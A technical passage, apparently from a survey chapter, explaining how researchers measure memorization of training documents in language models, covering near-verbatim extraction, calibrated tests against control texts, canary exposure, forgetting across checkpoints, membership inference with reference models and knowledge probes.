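The probability of an exact match leaves out continuations that are almost identical. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. Llama 1 13B produced the exact suffix with a probability of 0.143. The greedy continuation differed slightly and had a probability of 0.148, and another close variant had a probability of 0.067. The chance of getting one of these three versions was 0.358, two and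 a half times the chance of an exact match.

There are too many near matches to add up their probabilities directly. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token suffix has more than a trillion variants with at most two substitutions. Estimating the total by sampling is also slow, because a reliable estimate of a probability around 0.001 takes about 100,000 samples. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues instead use beam search, which extends several continuations in parallel and keeps only the most probable at each step, about 20 in this case. They then add up the probabilities of the final continuations that are close enough to the suffix. The sum is a lower bound on the true total and takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples. For OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia, counting near matches raised the share of extractable sequences from 1.42 to 2.57 per cent.

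Tiwari and Suh seem to have found the opposite, but they made a different comparison. They tested four-token names, sampling from the five most probable tokens, and found that 85 to 95 per cent were no easier to extract with errors than without. They compared the versions with errors against the exact version, while Cooper, Lemley and colleagues added the two together. A short name also has less room for harmless variation than a long sentence. If the model has to name Edda Quill, one wrong token can mean the wrong person, so an exact match is the better rule.

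### Comparing the result with unseen text

A high probability is evidence of memorization only if the model assigns a lower probability to similar text it never trained on. Hayes and colleagues checked this informally. They counted an example as extractable if half a million samples had at least a 90 per cent chance of reproducing it. By this measure, 4.4 per cent of the Enron examples were extractable, compared with 0.3 per cent of emails from a spam-filtering dataset that Pythia had not seen. The gap is large, but other differences between the two datasets may explain part of it.

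In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues turn such checks into a formal test. The tester takes *N* matched controls, *W*<sub>1</sub> to *W<sub>N</sub>*, and gives every text a score, such as the probability of its suffix after its prefix. The conformal p-value of a tested text *s* is

$$\hat{p}(s) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : \text{score}(W_i) \ge \text{score}(s)\}}{N+1}$$

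This is the share of all *N* + 1 texts, including *s* itself, that score at least as high as *s*. Before looking at any scores, the tester chooses an acceptable false-positive rate α, and then claims memorization only if the p-value is no higher than α. In practice this works as a threshold. With

$$K = \lfloor \alpha (N+1) \rfloor$$

the tested text has to score strictly higher than the *K*-th highest control.

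The guarantee follows from how *s* ranks among the controls. Suppose the model never trained on *s* or a near-duplicate, and the tester selected *s* in the same way as the controls. Then *s* is another draw from the same pool, so it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to *N* + 1. The chance that it ranks among the top *K* is *K*/(*N* + 1), which is at most α. Ties can only make a false positive less likely. The argument holds for any distribution of scores and for any extraction procedure that the tester fixes in advance and applies to every text alike.

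In the design with 600 reports, the 150 reports with no copies can serve as controls. For a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, *K* is 7, so a report has to score above the seventh-highest control, and the guaranteed rate is 7/151, or 4.6 per cent. The strictest test requires a report to score above all 150 controls, which guarantees a rate of 0.7 per cent. Guaranteeing 0.1 per cent would take at least 999 controls.

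The guarantee covers one text at a time. If the tester applies the 4.6 per cent threshold to all 150 single-copy reports, about seven will pass on average even if the model retains none of them. The tester therefore needs a stricter threshold or a standard correction for multiple tests to name particular reports as memorized. Estimating how many are memorized only requires subtracting the expected false positives from the number that pass. The guaranteed false positive rate is also an average over possible sets of controls. With 5,000 controls and a nominal rate of 0.1 per cent, the true rate for a particular set will usually lie between 0.03 and 0.2 per cent.

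A 400-token report contains 301 overlapping passages of 100 tokens. Neighbouring passages share most of their words, so the argument about ranks doesn't apply if the tester treats them as separate texts. The tester can instead give each report a single score, such as the score of its most probable suffix, and score each control the same way.

### What the comparison found on Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to OLMo 2 32B with 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from articles dated 2024, after its cutoff. Given a 50-token prefix, greedy decoding reproduced the next 10 tokens for 7.54 per cent of the training passages, but the false-positive floor was 1.84 per cent. Ordinary predictability could therefore account for about a quarter of the apparent extraction rate.

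| | 10-token suffix | 50-token suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages that greedy decoding reproduced | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive floor for greedy decoding | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Probability a suffix must exceed at a false-positive rate of 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Training passages above that probability, minus the false-positive rate | 1.06% | 2.64% |

With the longer suffix, greedy decoding reproduced a tenth as many training passages, but the number that the calibrated test identified as memorized more than doubled. An unseen 50-token suffix hardly ever has a probability above 1 in 100,000, so the test can detect a training passage whose suffix has a probability of only 1 in 10,000. Greedy decoding would almost certainly miss such a passage.

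The result is reliable only if the controls are text the model has not seen. Twelve of the 2024 control passages contained older text that was probably in the training data. At the strictest setting, where the highest-scoring control sets the threshold, removing these twelve raised the estimated share of memorized passages from 0.44 to 3.06 per cent.

If the controls are harder to predict than the tested texts, as texts from after the cutoff can be, the threshold will be too low and the true false-positive rate will be higher than the stated one. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that matching controls to tested texts by date and source is a best effort.

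### Testing a single book

An author or publisher usually wants to know about one particular book, so there is no population to sample. Cooper and colleagues paired each of four books known to be in Llama 3.1's training data with a book that the same author published after the model's cutoff. Dan Brown's *The Secret of Secrets*, for example, served as the control for *The Da Vinci Code*. They scored every overlapping 50-token suffix in both books, then removed passages that the newer book quotes from older sources, such as lines from Poe's "The Raven" in Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping*. They set the threshold at the highest remaining score in the newer book, rounded up to a power of ten.

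For Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds ranged from 10<sup>−27</sup> to 10<sup>−21</sup>. Over 50 tokens, a probability of 10<sup>−21</sup> corresponds to a geometric mean of 0.38 per token. Passages above the threshold covered 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3 per cent of *The Hunger Games* and 31.3 per cent of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Only one passage in Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct* exceeded the threshold.

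This version of the test has no guaranteed false-positive rate, because the threshold is the highest score in one control book, and a different book might contain a more predictable sentence. But the high figures don't depend on the exact threshold. With a threshold 100,000 times higher, 55.6 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* still passed.

Hardly anyone could get most of this text out of the model by sampling. For a passage with a probability of 10<sup>−21</sup>, a 95 per cent chance of one success takes about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> samples. At a thousand samples per second, that is nearly seven times the age of the universe. With 100,000 samples per passage, a user could expect to reproduce verbatim only 12.3 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*. Cooper and colleagues therefore want to reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that exceeds the threshold and can also be obtained in a realistic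 number of attempts. The threshold is what matters when testing for retention, while the number of attempts matters for judging the risk of a leak.

### When there are no good controls

Some texts have no close match outside the training data. There are no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle to use as controls, so a tester has to use other detective fiction, which gives a weaker comparison. The prior-aware score of Tiwari and colleagues needs no control texts. It is the ratio of a suffix's probability after its own prefix to its probability after random openings, and they used 5,000 random openings for each estimate. The ratio was only 2.9 for "Saginaw Bay", which ended a phrase about a tributary, but 3,358 for "Autonomie Club".

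To test whether this ratio tracks self-influence, they trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text and retrained it without each of 50 passages in turn. The ratio had a correlation of 0.71 with the effect of leaving the passage out, which is high enough to rank passages roughly but too low to settle a dispute about a single passage.

The ratio filters out phrases that are common everywhere, but not text that any competent model could work out from the prefix. For example, a suffix that continues a list of dates is very improbable after a random opening and very probable after the earlier dates, so it gets a high ratio even if the model never trained on that list. The cut-off also doesn't guarantee any particular false-positive rate, because Tiwari and colleagues set it at the average ratio for suffixes they considered easy to predict.

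### The objection that models complete unseen text

Liu and colleagues argue that completing a text does not prove that a model was trained on it. In their deletion experiment, models completed sequences even though the training data contained no exact copies of them. Even after the strictest filter, the models could list the dates and weekdays before Christmas, finish the alphabet, and continue a list of American presidents with their terms of office. One model filled in a dictionary website's standard sentence with the name of a mushroom, *Gyromitra infula*. Liu and colleagues also designed training sets that make a model complete a chosen text, even though searching the data for n-grams of any reasonable length would not find that text.

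Cooper and colleagues reply that Liu and colleagues treated near-duplicates of training text as unseen text, although completing those is memorization too. They add that a completion alone is not enough for a valid claim, because the tester has to compare it with controls. If the controls include similar lists of dates, the model will complete those too, the threshold will rise, and the list of dates will not pass.

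Comparing the document with control texts guards against false positives from lists and boilerplate, provided that the controls include such text. The comparison is less effective if someone has designed the training data to make the model complete a chosen text that the data doesn't contain. The chosen text would then score higher than the controls, and the tester would wrongly conclude that it was in the data. This matters if someone with access to the training data has a motive to mislead, but it is unlikely to explain why a model can complete an ordinary news report.

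The reply also concedes that passing the test shows only that the training data contained the passage or something very close to it. The test therefore can't show which of the forty websites that carried the ferry report was the source. A copyright owner may not care which copy the model learned from, but a tester who does care needs to measure self-influence.

### Why a failed extraction is not evidence of forgetting

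Most documents fail an extraction test even when the model certainly trained on them. In the Wikipedia experiment, more than 97 per cent of the training passages didn't reach the threshold for a 50-token suffix. *Killer Instinct* was in Llama 3.1's training data, but the test found almost no sign of it. The test limits false positives but not false negatives, so a failure doesn't show whether the model memorized the text.

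To show that a model has forgotten a document, a tester has to show that the model retained it at an earlier checkpoint and that the difference from the controls has since disappeared. A change from success to failure under greedy decoding doesn't show this. In the example with "Edda" and "Tom", the probability of the suffix fell by only 6 per cent. The result could easily reverse at a later checkpoint, since text that a model fails to reproduce at one point in training sometimes becomes extractable again.

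Recording the suffix's probability at every checkpoint, along with the controls' probabilities, is more informative. Suppose a report's suffix falls from a probability of 10<sup>−3</sup> to 10<sup>−12</sup> while the best control stays at 10<sup>−20</sup>. Nobody could extract the report by sampling any more, but the model still gives its suffix a probability 100 million times that of the best control. If the suffix's probability falls to the level of the controls, that prefix and suffix no longer provide evidence of retention. The model may still assign the whole document a slightly higher probability than it would have without training on it, which membership inference can sometimes detect, or it may still be able to answer a question about the document.

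## Measuring exposure and loss below the extraction threshold

Training on a text can raise its probability without making it extractable. A tester who planted the text can measure the rise by ranking the text against the alternatives they could have planted instead. For any other text, the tester has to compare its loss with the loss on other texts, or with another model's loss on the same text.

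### Ranking a planted canary

A low loss alone isn't evidence of memorization. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu et al., 2018) points out that any decent model of English assigns a higher probability to "Mary had a little lamb" than to "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training data. The paper introduced exposure, which compares a text only with alternatives that were equally likely to be inserted into the training data.

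The tester writes a sentence with a gap, such as "The random number is ...", fills the gap with a value drawn at random, and adds the sentence to the training data. After training, the tester puts every possible value in the gap, computes the model's probability for each version and sorts them. The canary's rank is its position in that list, starting from the most probable. If there are |*R*| possible values,

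$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |R| - \log_2 \text{rank}$$

With a million possible values, a canary has an exposure of about 19.9 bits at rank 1, about 10 bits at rank 1,000, and 1 bit at rank 500,000. Someone trying values in the order the model ranks them would find a canary of rank 1,000 on the thousandth attempt, compared with an average of about 500,000 attempts when guessing without the model.

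Exposure also serves as a significance test. If the model never trained on the canary, every rank is equally likely because the canary was drawn at random, so the chance of scoring at least *b* bits is about 2<sup>−*b*</sup>. Half of all such canaries score 1 bit or more, and about one in a thousand scores 10 or more.

A canary can rank first among all candidates and still not be extracted by greedy decoding. Carlini and colleagues trained a small model on 5 megabytes of financial news plus the sentence "The random number is 281265017". Of the billion possible nine-digit numbers, the model gave the planted one the highest probability, about 15 times that of the runner-up, which differed by a single digit. But greedy decoding would have failed at the first digit, where the model's most probable choice was 0. To recover the number, they had to search through the possible digit sequences, always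 extending the most probable one so far.

### Estimating the rank

Scoring a billion sentences is practical only with a small model. The simplest alternative is to score a random sample of the possible values. If 10 out of 10,000 sampled values are at least as probable as the canary, its exposure is about −log<sub>2</sub>(0.001), or 10 bits. If none are, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the exposure is above 11.7 bits.

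The sample size therefore limits the score. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) ranked some canaries against 19,999 codes sampled from a format with about 8.8 trillion possibilities. Their top score of 14.29 bits means that a canary ranked first among 20,000 codes, including itself, but it might rank much lower among all possible codes.

Carlini and colleagues also estimated ranks by fitting a skew-normal curve, a bell curve that can lean to one side, to the log-probabilities of sampled alternatives. The area under the curve beyond the canary's log-probability gives the estimated share of alternatives that are more probable than the canary. They compared the curve with the real distribution of a million alternatives and detected no mismatch. The resulting exposure estimate can exceed log<sub>2</sub>|*R*|, which helps to separate a canary that barely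 ranks first from one that ranks first by a wide margin. With about a billion possible values, their search always recovered the canary when its estimated exposure was above 33 bits and never when it was below 31.

With this method, an exposure estimate of 30 bits depends on the curve's extreme tail, where there are few samples or none. Such an estimate indicates that the canary is well ahead of the sampled alternatives, but the exact number is unreliable.

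### Why ordinary prose has no exposure score

The words of the ferry report were not drawn at random from a list. A tester could replace "143" with every number from 1 to 999 and find the rank of the original, but a model that never trained on the report would also rank some passenger numbers above others, so a high rank for 143 might only mean that it is a plausible number for a small ferry. Nik Khah's one-word edits had the same problem.

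A tester who writes the documents can include a randomly drawn detail in each one. Suppose each of the 600 test reports names a harbour master whose surname is drawn at random from a list of 1,024. The surname's exposure can then reach 10 bits. The model may well assign some surnames a higher probability than others, but this doesn't bias the average exposure, because every surname was equally likely to be drawn. If the model retained none of the names, exposure would average about 1.44 bits, with a standard error of about 0.12 over 150 reports. An average of 2 bits would be clear evidence of retention, even if the model could not reproduce any of the names.

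Another option is to attach a random prefix to a real text before training. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026) measures a training text's exposure by ranking its planted prefix against 256 fresh prefixes placed before the same text. With so few alternatives, a sampled estimate can't go much above 8 bits. Both approaches require access to the data before training and measure only whether the model associates the random part with its surroundings. The model could retain the rest of the report without retaining the surname.

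### How exposure falls when the canaries stop

Carlini and colleagues found that exposure jumped each time the model trained on the canary and tended to fall in between. Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) made the first systematic measurements of that fall in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*. They trained speech-recognition models for 100,000 steps on LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded audiobooks. The canaries were 320 sequences of seven or ten random words, read by a speech synthesizer, and each appeared 1 to 20 times in the data. Because some word sequences are harder than others, they subtracted the average loss of 11 reference models that had not trained on the canaries from each canary's loss before ranking them.

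After 50,000 steps, they removed the canaries and continued training. Over the next 10,000 steps, average exposure for canaries with 20 copies fell from 14.0 to 5.6 bits, which made them over 300 times harder to guess. After another 40,000 steps, average exposure was about 2 bits, only slightly above the level for canaries the model had never trained on.

They also trained a language model with 110 million parameters for one pass over C4, a large collection of web text. They inserted one batch of canaries made of random tokens 10, 50 or 90 per cent of the way through training, with 1 to 100 copies of each canary. Exposure reached only about 2 bits and returned to the chance level of 1 bit within 10,000 steps. All the copies of a canary were in the same batch, so even 100 copies produced only one update to the weights. The result is therefore weak evidence about exposure when 100 copies are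 spread across a training run.

For image classifiers, Jagielski and colleagues used membership inference instead of exposure. They trained two branches from one checkpoint, added a batch of unusual images to one of them, and tested whether the predictions revealed which branch had trained on the images. The test's precision, the share of its positive answers that were right, took about 20,000 steps to fall below 70 per cent with ten copies of each image, but was already below that after 200 steps with one copy. The membership test was still right about 70 per cent of the time at 20,000 steps, when the classifier's accuracy on the ten-copy images had levelled off, so a plateau in accuracy does not show that a model has completely forgotten the images.

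What counts as forgotten also depends on what the tester knows. Jagielski and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that learns the average of some numbers. Each training step with learning rate η replaces the model's estimate θ with

$$(1-2\eta)\,\theta + 2\eta x$$

where *x* is the next number. If two runs differ in one number and then train on identical data, each further step multiplies the gap between them by 1 − 2η. With η = 0.1, the gap after 100 steps is about two ten-billionths of its original size, but it never reaches zero.

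A tester who can repeat the training run exactly could in principle still detect the gap, but one who doesn't know the order of the data can't distinguish it from the differences that a random order produces. In an experiment with a simple image classifier, a tester who knew the order could still identify the training images with 97 per cent accuracy after 95 more passes over the data. A failed membership test therefore means that the trace is too weak for that test, and a tester with a closer reference model might still find it.

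### Why the design of a canary changes its score

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested how much canary scores depend on the experimental setup. They fine-tuned existing models, so the sizes of the effects won't carry over to pretraining. In one experiment, they trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to classify bank customers' questions. The canaries were customers' names with random four-digit codes, which gives a maximum exposure of 13.29 bits. Each canary appeared eight times, all within either the first, middle or last fifth of training.

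| Position of the eight copies | Median exposure, constant learning rate | Median exposure, falling learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 3.68 | 8.76 |
| Middle fifth | 8.74 | 8.16 |
| Last fifth | 13.29 | 1.32 |

With a constant learning rate, copies seen later in training scored higher because the model had less time to forget them. When the rate fell towards zero, the last copies hardly changed the weights. Pretraining usually ends with a low learning rate, so a tester can't assume that the model best retains the documents it saw last.

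Schwarzschild and colleagues trained a model that processes images and text on two copies of each canary. Exposure was higher when the copies were 125 updates apart than when they were 16 apart, even when the last copy came at about the same time. Adding other canaries with 8 or 16 copies also raised the median exposure of single-copy canaries from 4.11 to 6.99 bits. Perhaps the extra canaries taught the model the general task of recalling a code from its surroundings.

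Whether the model's input already contained the code during training had the largest effect. When it did, GPT-OSS-20B learned to copy the code from the input. After 64 copies, it reproduced any code shown in the input, but median exposure was below 1.2 bits when the code was hidden from the test prompt. When the code was also hidden from the input during training, exposure reached the maximum by 16 copies. A test prompt that includes the code would make the models from both training conditions look as if they had memorized it.

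Something similar can happen within an ordinary document. "Saltmere" occurs twice in the ferry report, and a model can predict the second occurrence by copying the first. A high probability on the second occurrence is therefore weak evidence of retention, so a tester looking for a particular name should score its first occurrence.

The amount of other training data also changes the result. Carlini and colleagues found that one copy of a canary in a small translation model's training data made the canary 1,000 times more likely than chance, and that the model fully memorized it after four copies. Google's email-completion model, Smart Compose, trained on billions of word sequences, and 10,000 copies of a canary produced an exposure of only 10 bits.

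The canary's text also affects its score. Carlini and colleagues recommend very unusual text for estimating the worst case and ordinary-looking text for estimating the average. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) describes generating canaries automatically by high-temperature sampling, which flattens a model's probabilities so that it chooses unlikely words more often. A canary designed to be easy to memorize is useful for checking whether a training method protects private data, but its score is likely to overstate how well the model retains a typical news report.

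### Comparing losses with a reference model

Most documents contain no planted canary, so a tester has to use the model's loss on the text. The simplest form of membership inference classifies a document as training data if its loss is below a threshold. A variant called the zlib ratio divides the log-probability by the text's compressed size to adjust for simple or repetitive text. Another, Min-K%, averages the log-probabilities of only the least probable tokens, often the lowest 20 per cent, on the theory that training raises even those.

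None of these scores removes much of the difference in difficulty between documents. In the coin-flip experiment by Banaei and colleagues, which matched inserted and held-back documents on difficulty, plain loss had an AUC of 0.519 and Min-K% had 0.527, both close to the chance level of 0.5. The best score that used only the tested model reached 0.566. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes an earlier evaluation by Duan and colleagues in which such scores also performed barely better than chance on Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters.

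A reference model helps because it shows how difficult the document is for a similar model that didn't train on it. If *L<sub>M</sub>*(*d*) is the average log-probability per token that the tested model gives to document *d*, and *L*<sub>ref</sub>(*d*) is the reference model's, the score is

$$r(d) = L_M(d) - L_{\text{ref}}(d)$$

If the tested model's loss on the ferry report is 2.9 nats per token and the reference model's is 3.1, the score is 0.2. A tester would then compare this score with the scores of held-back reports.

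The reference model has to resemble the tested one closely. Banaei and colleagues obtained an AUC of only 0.603 when they used the checkpoint from just before the insertions as the reference, because the model had learned much else since. The AUC was 0.745 with a separate run that used the same data mixture in a different order, and 0.767 with their control run. An outsider could in principle train a model similar to the reordered one, but would need the developer's recipe and data mixture.

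A high AUC may still come from differences between the groups of documents. Training a classifier on the text alone, without the language model, can test for this. *Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) applied this test to WikiMIA, a popular benchmark that compares Wikipedia articles about events before and after a model's training cutoff. The classifier only counted words, yet it reached an AUC of 0.97. On a fairer benchmark, which drew both groups from the same source, it reached 0.646. Adding a score for how well Pythia's samples matched each document's real continuation raised the AUC by 0.009, within the margin of error.

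### Membership inference with 128 reference models

Most tests use one reference model or none, which might explain their poor results. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* by running LiRA (the likelihood ratio attack), one of the most powerful known methods, on models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. For each model size, they trained 128 reference models, each on a random half of a large pool of web documents, so about half of these models had trained on any given document.

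This produces two distributions of losses for each document, one from models that trained on it and one from models that didn't. LiRA estimates how likely the tested model's loss is under each distribution and takes the ratio:

$$\Lambda(d) = \frac{p\big(\text{loss}(d) \mid \text{trained on } d\big)}{p\big(\text{loss}(d) \mid \text{not trained on } d\big)}$$

A ratio above 1 suggests that the model trained on the document. The distance between the averages of the two distributions is the document's self-influence, measured by loss. LiRA is a test of which distribution a given model belongs to, which is difficult to determine if the two overlap.

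Scores for training documents and unseen documents usually overlapped. When Hayes and colleagues trained each model for one pass over an amount of data suited to its size, the AUC was 0.592 for the smallest model, peaked at 0.699 for the one with 85 million parameters, and was 0.553 for the largest. More reference models would hardly have helped, since going from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2 per cent. Repetition made a bigger difference. A model with 44 million parameters had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass over its full dataset and 0.744 after two passes over half of it.

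Answers about individual documents were also unstable. When Hayes and colleagues changed the random seed and the tested model, the probability of correctly identifying a training document had an average standard deviation of 0.143. For many documents that probability was close to 0.5, so a different seed could easily reverse the answer.

### Membership and extraction can disagree

Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 documents with the highest LiRA scores for a model with 140 million parameters. Of these, 713 were training documents, so the scores contained information about membership. But when they prompted the model with each document's first 50 tokens, the probability of generating the next 50 was only about 1 in 100,000 per sample for the most extractable training document. At that rate, it would take about 230,000 samples to have a 90 per cent chance of extracting those tokens.

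Membership inference depends on how much training changed a document's probability, while extraction depends on how high that probability is after training. Suppose that training lowers the loss on a 50-token passage from 3.0 to 2.9 nats per token. The passage becomes about 150 times more probable, which comparison with a good reference model might reveal, but its probability is still only about 10<sup>−63</sup>, far too low for extraction. With a widely copied software licence, the probability is high enough for extraction, but training on one particular copy barely changes it.

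Maricato found extractable text in a setting where membership scores had added no information. The test used 500 documents from Pythia's training data that contained an email address or telephone number. Given the text just before the address or number, Pythia 6.9B produced it exactly within 32 samples for 83 documents (16.6 per cent), and didn't produce it after an unrelated prompt. Maricato attributes each of these leaks to the specific document, but the comparison with an unrelated prompt can't fully establish that. The model might have constructed an email address from a name earlier in the text, or learned it from other pages by the same author. The extraction and membership experiments also used different documents, so they don't show that the two measures disagree about the same text.

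If an extraction test produces several candidate continuations, membership scores do little to help choose the right one. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, generated 20 continuations for each of 1,000 passages that occurred once in GPT-Neo's training data. The most probable continuation was correct 50.8 per cent of the time, and using the best membership score raised this to only 51.0 per cent.

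The scores were more useful for deciding whether to trust the chosen continuation. Probability alone had an AUC of 0.83 to 0.88 on this task, depending on how the model generated the candidates. A score that compared the continuation's probability with and without its prefix had an AUC of 0.88 to 0.91. This task is much easier than ordinary membership inference, because the wrong continuations were the model's own guesses and the benchmark's designers had chosen passages that were fairly easy to extract.

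### How many copies it takes

More copies should make a document easier to detect, but two studies from 2026 give very different impressions of how many are needed. For Nik Khah's sentences from novels, plain loss with OLMo-2 1B had an AUC of 0.66 for sentences with 1 to 9 copies, 0.59 for 10 to 99 copies, and 0.57 for 100 to 999 copies, though these differences are within the margin of error.

Banaei and colleagues, by contrast, found that the effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies. Inserting one copy of an arXiv paper raised its average log-probability by 0.023 nats per token, 8 copies raised it by 0.159, and 32 copies by 0.726. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of held-back papers, the test detected 6 per cent of papers with one copy, 41 per cent with four and 79 per cent with eight. These detection rates are rough because there were only about 100 pairs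 of papers at each copy count.

Differences between the studies could explain the contrast. Nik Khah measured sentences of 10 to 16 words, while Banaei and colleagues measured whole papers, which average out much of the noise from individual tokens. Those papers also appeared near the end of training, and Banaei and colleagues had a nearly identical control run. Their results show what is possible under almost ideal conditions, so Nik Khah's are a better guide to what an outsider can learn about a naturally occurring sentence.

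Nik Khah found one sign of memory in famous lines, which had about 1,200 copies each. The median gap in loss between the original line and an edited version grew from 0.55 nats per token in a 1-billion-parameter model to 0.79 at 7 billion and 0.93 at 13 billion. The lines were equally famous for all three models, so fame alone can't explain the growth. But there were only twelve lines, and a larger model may be better at judging which word fits.

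### One document and an average over many

A raised probability for a document, measured against suitable controls, is evidence that the model trained on that document or something similar. It doesn't show that anyone could extract the text or that the model could answer a question about it. The smallest rise a tester can detect depends mostly on how many documents they can average over.

The differences within Banaei and colleagues' pairs had a standard deviation σ of 0.0309 nats per token. With *N* pairs and a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level, a tester has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average effect of about

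$$\delta = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)\,\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

| Number of matched pairs | Smallest average effect the test would usually detect (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.077 |
| 13 | 0.021 |
| 150 | 0.0063 |
| 4,832 | 0.0011 |

Thirteen pairs are enough to detect the average effect of one copy (0.022), but the effect would have to be about three and a half times as large to be detectable from a single pair. These figures assume a nearly identical control run. With the earlier checkpoint as the reference, Banaei and colleagues needed 87 pairs instead of 13.

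When individual documents were inserted into the training data once, a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of held-back documents caught only 3.8 per cent of the inserted ones. If one in 500 screened documents was in the training data, more than 99 per cent of those flagged would be false alarms. With a separate threshold for each source, Banaei and colleagues detected 52 per cent of StackExchange posts but only 5.5 per cent of arXiv papers.

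A tester can split a long document, such as a book, into passages and combine their scores, as in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024). This reduces the noise from individual tokens, but not the differences between whole documents. If a book is unusually easy for the tested model compared with the reference, all its passages will be too, and adding more will make the wrong answer look more certain.

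Combining scores from many documents has a similar weakness. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) describes a test that combines weak scores over a whole collection, but the test requires a comparison set of similar documents that the model can't have trained on. One suggestion is to compare a published book with its author's rejected drafts. The published version is probably more polished, though, and a model might give it a higher probability for that reason alone.

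## Testing whether the document's content is still known

Extraction and loss tests measure how well the model predicts the document's words. Knowledge probes test whether it still knows the content, using prompts that vary in how closely they follow the original text.

### From the original sentence to the activations

| Kind of probe | Example for the ferry report | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
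| Original sentence with a gap | "... with 143 people aboard. Harbour master ___" | Edda Quill |
| Paraphrase with a gap | "After the *Orla Finn* ran aground, the official who shut the port was ___" | Edda Quill |
| Question | "Who shut Saltmere harbour after the ferry ran aground?" | Edda Quill |
| Question combining sentences | "For how many hours did the port stay shut after the *Orla Finn* hit a sandbank?" | Eleven |
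| Linear probe | The model's activations after it reads a question and a proposed answer | "Correct" or "incorrect" |

Most language models predict each word only from the text before it, so the gap has to come at the end of the prompt. The tester records the log-probability of the missing words. A high score on the original sentence shows that the model links the name to its original context, but not that it could use the name anywhere else. This test is easier to pass than exact-match extraction because the model only has to get the name right. A low score shows only that this prompt doesn't elicit the detail. As a control, the tester uses the same kind of gap in held-back reports, since "Edda Quill" may just be a plausible name for a harbour master.

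If the score stays high when the tester rewords the sentence, the model's knowledge doesn't depend on one sequence of words. A drop is harder to interpret, because the new sentence may be clumsy or vague. The tester can check this by putting the whole report in the prompt before the reworded sentence. If the model still can't complete the sentence, the wording is the problem. The tester should also reword sentences from held-back reports in the same way, to check whether the new wording makes the answer easier to guess.

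A correct answer to a question shows that the model can produce the detail. A wrong answer may only reflect the question format, because a model that has only been pretrained often continues a question with more questions. Including a few answered questions about other documents in the prompt usually helps. The tester measures how often the model guesses correctly by asking the same questions about reports held back from training.

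When a question combines two sentences, the model may fail because it lacks one of the facts or because it can't put them together, so the tester should also ask for each fact separately. A correct answer can also be misleading, because a model that has retained only "closed the port for eleven hours" could answer "eleven" without connecting the closure to the *Orla Finn*. Replacing the ferry's name with an invented one is a good control, because if the model still answers "eleven", it didn't use the name.

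A linear probe doesn't depend on the model's output at all. The tester runs text through the model, records the activations *h* at one layer, and trains a classifier of the form

$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

where the classifier learns *W* and *b* from labelled examples and *g* turns the result into a probability. High accuracy on new examples shows that the activations contain the information. Low accuracy, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, can mean either that the information is absent or that the classifier is too simple to find it. Because the classifier itself learns from examples, a linear probe needs more controls than the other tests.

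### Three depths of probe at OLMo checkpoints

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tracked how scores rose and fell on three kinds of probe, which tested original sentences, paraphrases and combined facts. They had GPT-4 write 120 passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, with five probes of each kind per passage. Each probe was a sentence with its short ending removed.

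In one experiment, researchers resumed OLMo's training from checkpoints saved after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. They inserted forty passages into the training data ten times each, word for word, at intervals of 100 steps. They inserted another forty on the same schedule but in different words each time, and a final forty only once. Training then continued for 1,500 steps without insertions.

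The log-probability of the missing words peaks a few steps after an insertion, so Chang and colleagues took the highest value in the next 50 steps as the peak. Write ℓ<sub>*t*</sub>(*q*) for the log-probability of the missing words in probe *q* just before training step *t*, *t<sub>i</sub>* for the step of the *i*-th insertion, and *m<sub>i</sub>* for the step of the peak that follows it. Effectivity is the immediate gain from one insertion:

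$$\mathcal{E}(q,i) = \ell_{m_i}(q) - \ell_{t_i}(q)$$

Retainability is the fraction of the whole gain that remains *t* steps after the last peak. With *N* insertions,

$$\mathcal{R}(q,t) = \frac{\ell_{m_N+t}(q) - \ell_{t_1}(q)}{\ell_{m_N}(q) - \ell_{t_1}(q)}$$

Suppose the log-probability of "Edda Quill" is −8 before the model trains on the ferry report, rises to −5 at the peak, and later falls to −7. The effectivity is 3 nats, and the retainability is

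$$\frac{-7-(-8)}{-5-(-8)} = \frac{1}{3}$$

The name was about 20 times as probable at the peak as before the insertion, and it was still about 2.7 times as probable at the later checkpoint.

If training barely raised a probe's score, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio can take almost any value, so Chang and colleagues removed outliers. A more serious problem is that the formula counts every change since the first insertion as an effect of the passage. Suppose the score for names in held-back reports was still −8 at the peak but had risen to −7.5 by the later checkpoint. Half of the remaining gain would then have come from other training, and the corrected fraction would be 0.5/3, or one sixth. Chang and colleagues couldn't make this correction because they held back none of their 120 passages.

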